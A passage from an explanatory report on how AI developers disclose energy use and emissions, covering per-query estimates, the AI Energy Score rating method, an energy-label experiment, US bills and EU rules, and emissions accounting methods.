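An average per query also doesn't give the total electricity used. Nautilus' *How to Tame AI's Voracious Appetite for Energy* reports OpenAI's estimate, from March 2026, that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, sending billions of queries a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, a billion queries use 340 MWh, so a billion a day would exceed the electricity used to train GPT-3 in under four days. The total depends on how many billions of queries people send, and "billions" is too vague to calculate it.

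Averages also go out of date. Google reported in *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in 12 months. A figure from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to 2026, yet a Google spokesperson still described 0.24 Wh as the current value in the Nautilus article of June 2026. The fall is good news about efficiency, but because of the rebound effect it cannot show that Google's total energy use for AI fell.

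### Company reports and the newer developers

The large technology companies do publish totals in annual environmental reports. Axios compared these reports in July 2026 with the help of Alex de Vries-Gao, whose 2023 commentary was the source of the 3 Wh figure for ChatGPT. The new reports from Google, Amazon and Microsoft showed emissions and water use still rising. On transparency alone, de Vries-Gao ranked Meta first, though its 2026 report had not yet come out, followed by Google and Microsoft at roughly the same level, and Amazon last.

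Each company leaves out something different. Amazon does not say how much electricity it consumes. Google gives no company-wide figure for water efficiency, saying that a global average hides local risks. De Vries-Gao estimates from Google's data that the company would rank last. Only Meta counts the water that power stations use to supply its electricity, and de Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times the water used in its data centres. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, thought it "probably not totally fair" to hold the companies responsible for that water, though he called the question legitimate.

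Microsoft also made progress by publishing water and power figures for individual data centres for the first time, which would help with Strubell's request for information about location. But company-wide totals still combine AI with email, video and other services, and per-prompt figures cover one narrow use of AI. Without the breakdown by workload that Strubell asked for in 2025, outsiders can't work out how the per-prompt figures relate to the company-wide totals.

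OpenAI and Anthropic have not even published totals. In August 2026, *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported that neither company had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions or issued a sustainability report, although both were preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026), a briefing by a climate advocate, said that Anthropic had never disclosed any environmental data.

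But both companies have cited outside estimates that suited them. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* rebuts the 3 Wh figure with Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.3 Wh. When Axios asked about energy use in 2025 for *AI's climate impact is still a black box*, Anthropic shared no figures of its own and referred the reporter to a blog post arguing that using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment. These estimates may well be right, but a company that knows the true figure has little excuse for citing someone else's estimate instead.

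No developer had published a comparison of its own models' energy use by September 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Gamazaychikov told the outlet that if developers thought the Sustainable AI Group's new estimates were wrong, he hoped they would prove it with real data. This hope is in tension with the paper he wrote with Strubell, which argued that exaggerated estimates make developers more secretive. Google's behaviour gives the hope some support, since the company presented its 0.24 Wh figure as substantially lower than many public estimates.

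Campaigners are now using estimates to press for disclosure too. In December 2026 the environmental law group ClientEarth and the research group Leitmotiv complained to the United Nations about OpenAI's emissions. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI被指排放将超挪威爱尔兰总和，环保组织向联合国投诉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the groups want independent UN experts to set out OpenAI's responsibilities, including for publishing emissions data. Nowak and van Veen (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*, cite Leitmotiv's estimate that OpenAI could add 115.78 million tonnes of CO2 between 2026 and 2030, more than Norway and Ireland emit together in a year. Because OpenAI's total covers five years, it would average about 23 million tonnes a year, or roughly a fifth of the two countries' combined annual emissions. That is still a very large amount, and only OpenAI has the data to correct the estimate.

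California may soon require companies to disclose some of that data. From November 2026, its law SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. Mirza (2026), in *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*, reports that a court has halted the part of the law covering emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain. A developer that rents its computing would normally count much of its footprint there.

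## The reporting standards and legislation Strubell has supported

Strubell has supported both voluntary and compulsory measures, nearly always with others. In 2024 Strubell endorsed a bill that would have let companies choose whether to report, and a year later co-wrote a paper asking governments to require companies to report.

### Energy ratings for AI models

In August 2024, Strubell and six co-authors argued in a *Nature* comment, *Light bulbs have energy ratings — so why can’t AI chatbots?* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2024), that existing green policy mechanisms offer a way to deal with AI's rising energy use and environmental impact. Six months later, several of them launched an energy rating for AI models, the AI Energy Score, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its first leaderboard covered 166 models across ten tasks, including text and image generation (Hugging Face, *Announcing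 AI Energy Score Ratings*, 2025).

To rate a model on a task, the project runs it on 1,000 queries, drawn equally from three existing datasets. Every model runs on the same type of chip, Nvidia's H100, and handles one query at a time. The project repeats the run ten times and averages the electricity the GPUs used. It then rates the model from one to five stars against others on the same task or, for text generation, against others in the same size class. The project recalculates the stars about every six months, so a model can lose stars without using more energy.

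The cut-offs for the stars are unclear because AI Energy Score describes two different rules. One divides the range of energy use into five equal parts, and the other gives five stars to the most efficient fifth of models. Within one class of text generators on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, energy use varies 62-fold, starting at 1.31 Wh per 1,000 queries. Under the first rule, a model in that class could use 13 times as much energy as the most efficient one and still get five stars.

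AI Energy Score lists Strubell among seven people involved, and Salesforce named Carnegie Mellon as a partner alongside Hugging Face and the AI developer Cohere. Strubell's clearest contribution is to the method, which adapts the one Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell used in *Power Hungry Processing* and keeps its three datasets per task and ten repetitions.

A standard test can reveal differences that users would otherwise miss. In December 2025 the project reported on 40 open models. According to Fortune (2025), reasoning models used 30 times as much power on average as models without reasoning or with it switched off. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* adds that some used 150 to 700 times as much as their base model, partly because they generated hundreds of times as many tokens. One label per model may therefore be too few, since changing a setting can greatly change how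 much power the same model uses.

Testing models under identical conditions makes them comparable, but those conditions differ from real use. Companies save energy by handling many requests at once, which the test doesn't allow. The score also leaves out the energy used by other parts of the server and by cooling, and it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. The first text generator on the leaderboard is distilgpt2, a compressed version of a model from 2019 that could not replace a modern chatbot. The project advises users to consider accuracy and speed as well. The rating is useful for choosing between two models that can both do a job, but much less useful for estimating a company's footprint.

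The most widely used models are the hardest to include. The project can download and test an open model, but the developer of a closed model has to run the test itself, using the project's software. AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal* then asks the developer to upload the logs and vouch that they are accurate and unaltered. The project relies on this promise, which it describes as the usual standard for energy ratings.

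There are technical obstacles too. The model must run on H100s and work with one of two Hugging Face software libraries. Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs, so it would have to adapt the model to a chip it doesn't use for the service, and might then get a poor rating. Salesforce promised to be the first to disclose scores for its proprietary models, but it had helped create the score. At the launch, Hugging Face said it especially wanted to test proprietary models with millions of daily users. The December 2025 study included models from OpenAI and Google, but only ones they had released openly.

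### How people respond to an energy label

A rating saves energy only if people act on it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested whether they would, with 365 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant chose between two fictional chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Of the 192 people who saw only those stars, 4.7% chose the weaker chatbot. The other 173 also saw an energy label, similar to the European Union's for household appliances, that gave the stronger chatbot an F and the weaker one a B. In that group, 39.3% chose the weaker chatbot.

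Both chatbots were in fact the same model, GPT-4o mini, but people who saw the label and picked the efficient chatbot were less satisfied than those who picked the other (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, where people perceived the answers as worse because they expected them to be. That is plausible, but participants chose their own chatbot, and people who care about energy may also judge AI more harshly. The low expectations probably came from the three performance stars rather than the energy label. The label might not have this effect if both models were shown as equally capable.

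The 39.3% is probably close to a best case, because participants had no work of their own at stake and the label was one of the few pieces of information they had. Klesel and Messer also expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory.

A good rating might also encourage people to use AI more, because they feel they have already done their part. Participants who chose the efficient chatbot sent a median of 4.5 prompts, against 4 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Klesel and Messer calculated that this test had a statistical power of only about 5%, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The session also took about ten minutes, too short to show how habits change.

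Stars could mislead people about total energy use in another way, because they compare a model only with others that do the same task. Generating an image takes far more energy than classifying text, so an image generator with five stars can still use a lot of energy.

### A voluntary bill and a proposal for incentives

Strubell's clearest personal endorsement of legislation came in February 2024, when four Democratic members of Congress introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers introduce legislation to measure, report environmental impacts of AI* that Strubell said understanding of AI's impact was still "limited by access to the necessary data and standards for reporting". Strubell called the bill a roadmap for understanding the relationship between AI and the environment, and said this would be critical to making AI's overall effect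 on both the environment and society positive.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* would have given the Environmental Protection Agency two years to study the environmental impact of AI models and hardware over their whole lives, from mining to electronic waste. The study would also have covered strain on local grids and water supplies, rebound effects, and AI's environmental benefits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, would have convened academics, companies and civil society groups to work out how to measure these effects. NIST would then have set up a voluntary system for companies to report their impacts.

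The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Common standards would have been valuable, since the figures that OpenAI, Google and Mistral published in 2025 are hard to compare. But a voluntary system would have done little about secrecy, since a company with poor figures could have stayed out of it. NIST would also have had to take "privileged business information" into account before publishing what companies submitted.

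In May 2025, Strubell and two Carnegie Mellon colleagues proposed tax incentives or direct investment to encourage data centre operators to publish open data on their energy use, so that communities could measure the impact for themselves (Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan, 2025). The proposal, in their *MIT Technology Review* essay *AI's Energy Impact Is Still Small*, was part of a larger plan to rebuild the electricity system with public and private money.

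The essay also compares AI with other sources of new electricity demand. The United States generated about 4,300 billion kWh in 2024, and Samaras and colleagues expected it to need another 1,000 to 1,200 billion kWh or more within a decade. Electric vehicles would account for almost half the increase, newly electrified buildings and industry for 30%, and AI and data centres for 22%. They called AI's share small but the most urgent, because data centres are growing fast and cluster in a few places, such as Virginia, where they already used 25% of the electricity.

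Whether the share is small depends on the forecast. If demand grows by 1,200 billion kWh, 22% of that is 264 billion. But the essay also cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres could use 6% to 12% of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4%. At 12%, even if total generation didn't grow, data centres would need about 327 billion kWh more than they do now, so the increase within a few years would exceed the essay's figure for the whole decade. At 6%, they would need about 69 billion more. Such a wide range is a good argument for collecting the data the essay calls for.

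### The four proposals of 2025

*Misinformation by Omission*, which came out the following month, went further. Luccioni and colleagues, including Strubell, made four proposals:

1. Developers should measure the energy use and emissions of their models at each stage and publish the results along with their methods. Cloud providers and companies that sell access to models should publish detailed data too.
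2. Organizations that use AI should count it in their own environmental accounts and write disclosure requirements into their contracts with suppliers.
3. Standards bodies should agree on common methods, and there should be a system for verifying the figures.
4. Governments should require reporting, which for companies in the AI industry could mean figures for each model, pattern of use and physical site.

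The proposals depend on one another. A company whose staff use ChatGPT needs data from OpenAI to account properly for the resulting emissions, and it can compare that data with a rival's only if both developers use the same method.

Customers have some power to demand the data. The AI Energy Score project offers template contract wording under which a supplier that fails to disclose its energy use may be in breach. A small business could hardly impose these terms on OpenAI, but a government might. Luccioni and colleagues ask governments to require transparency whenever they buy AI.

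Verification is further off. Luccioni and colleagues pointed to work by the International Organization for Standardization, the OECD and the Green Software Foundation, but warned that formal standards could take years. They recommended interim methods, including the AI Energy Score. But for closed models, the score relies on the developer's unverified claims, which falls well short of the verification they want. A 2026 G7 overview of ways to measure AI's energy and resource use lists voluntary standards, voluntary company studies and open-source tools.

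Luccioni and colleagues suggest that governments could enforce a legal duty to report by denying companies that don't report access to public markets or funding. This could be effective against OpenAI and Anthropic because they plan to sell shares to the public.

### Location-based accounting

Luccioni and colleagues also want companies to change how they calculate emissions from their electricity use. Location-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the grid that supplied the power. Market-based accounting credits the company for the renewable energy contracts and certificates it has bought. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions, allows the market-based method.

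To see how much the two can differ, suppose a company runs a data centre on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2e per MWh. It buys renewable certificates for most of its electricity, and its consumption doubles in the second year.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 100,000 MWh | 200,000 MWh |
| Certificates bought | 90,000 MWh | 190,000 MWh |
| Location-based emissions | 40,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes |
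| Market-based emissions | 4,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |

Certificates cover all but 10,000 MWh of the company's electricity in both years, so its market-based figure stays at 4,000 tonnes while its demand on the grid doubles. Luccioni and colleagues argue that certificates let companies greatly under-report their emissions, and compare this to the problem that has damaged the credibility of carbon offsets. They want governments or standard-setters to require location-based accounting for AI services. The two methods give different results for Meta, whose reported emissions from training two of its Llama 4 models fell from 1,999 tonnes to zero once it counted its purchases.

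The case for requiring the location-based figure is strong, but the market-based figure is also useful. A company may pay for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, and its location-based figure would barely reflect this. Readers could judge such purchases for themselves if they had both figures and the electricity use behind them. A grid average is also wrong for a data centre that runs on its own gas turbines. The AI Energy Score project recommends using the turbines' own emissions instead, which are about 402 grams of CO2e per kWh for an efficient type.

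### What became of the rules

Luccioni and colleagues named several existing disclosure laws that they wanted governments to build on. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, a February 2026 survey by Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and two legal scholars, reports that some of those laws have since lost much of their force. Strubell did not co-write the survey.

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to report on their environmental impact, but an amendment agreed in December 2025 significantly reduced its scope and obligations. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) halted its climate disclosure rules. That leaves state laws such as California's SB 253, which covers a company's total emissions rather than those of each AI model.

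The EU's AI Act is still the only law in the survey's eleven jurisdictions that requires developers to disclose the energy use of AI models, but it has two large gaps. First, it requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation and energy used in training, but doesn't mention inference. A code of practice adds the computation used for inference, and most major AI companies have signed it, but they can opt out and show compliance with the Act in other ways. Second, the information goes only to authorities that must keep it confidential. Strubell wants disclosure largely to inform researchers and customers, but they can't see this information.

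The survey recommends extending the Act to inference and making the figures public. It also recommends that developers display an energy rating, such as the AI Energy Score, where customers sign up. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov lead the AI Energy Score, so they are partly recommending their own work. Displaying a rating at sign-up would at least cover closed models, whose developers can currently ignore the rating.

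### The 2026 bill and reporting by data centre

In June 2026 Markey and Beyer, two of the sponsors of the 2024 bill, introduced a stricter version. The table compares the 2024 text with the summary of the new bill from Senator Markey's office (2026).

| | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who would report | Companies that develop or operate AI and choose to take part | AI data centres |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | Fines |
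| NIST's consortium | Identifies what standards and measurements are needed | Sets measurement standards for the reports |
| EPA study | Yes | Yes |

The announcement lists nine organizations that endorse the new bill but does not mention Strubell, whose 2024 statement was about a voluntary system. Strubell's 2025 paper calls for compulsory reporting, but that is not enough to count them as a supporter of this bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

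Fines would address the main weakness of the 2024 bill, but Luccioni and colleagues asked for more than reporting by data centre. Two data centres can have the same emissions even if one runs efficient search software and the other runs reasoning models that use far more energy per request. Site totals would not help a customer choose between models or show which kinds of AI are driving the growth in demand.

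Site reports would be more useful to people who live nearby. A figure for energy per request would not help them, because the whole site's water and power use is what matters locally. Public Citizen, a campaign group that endorsed both bills, says communities can't judge a proposed data centre when developers keep the details secret with non-disclosure agreements.

Outsiders could also check the two kinds of report against each other. If developers published the energy each model uses per request, the number of requests and where they ran them, outsiders could calculate the total energy use and compare it with the electricity use that the data centres reported. The comparison could reveal whether a developer had understated its energy use.
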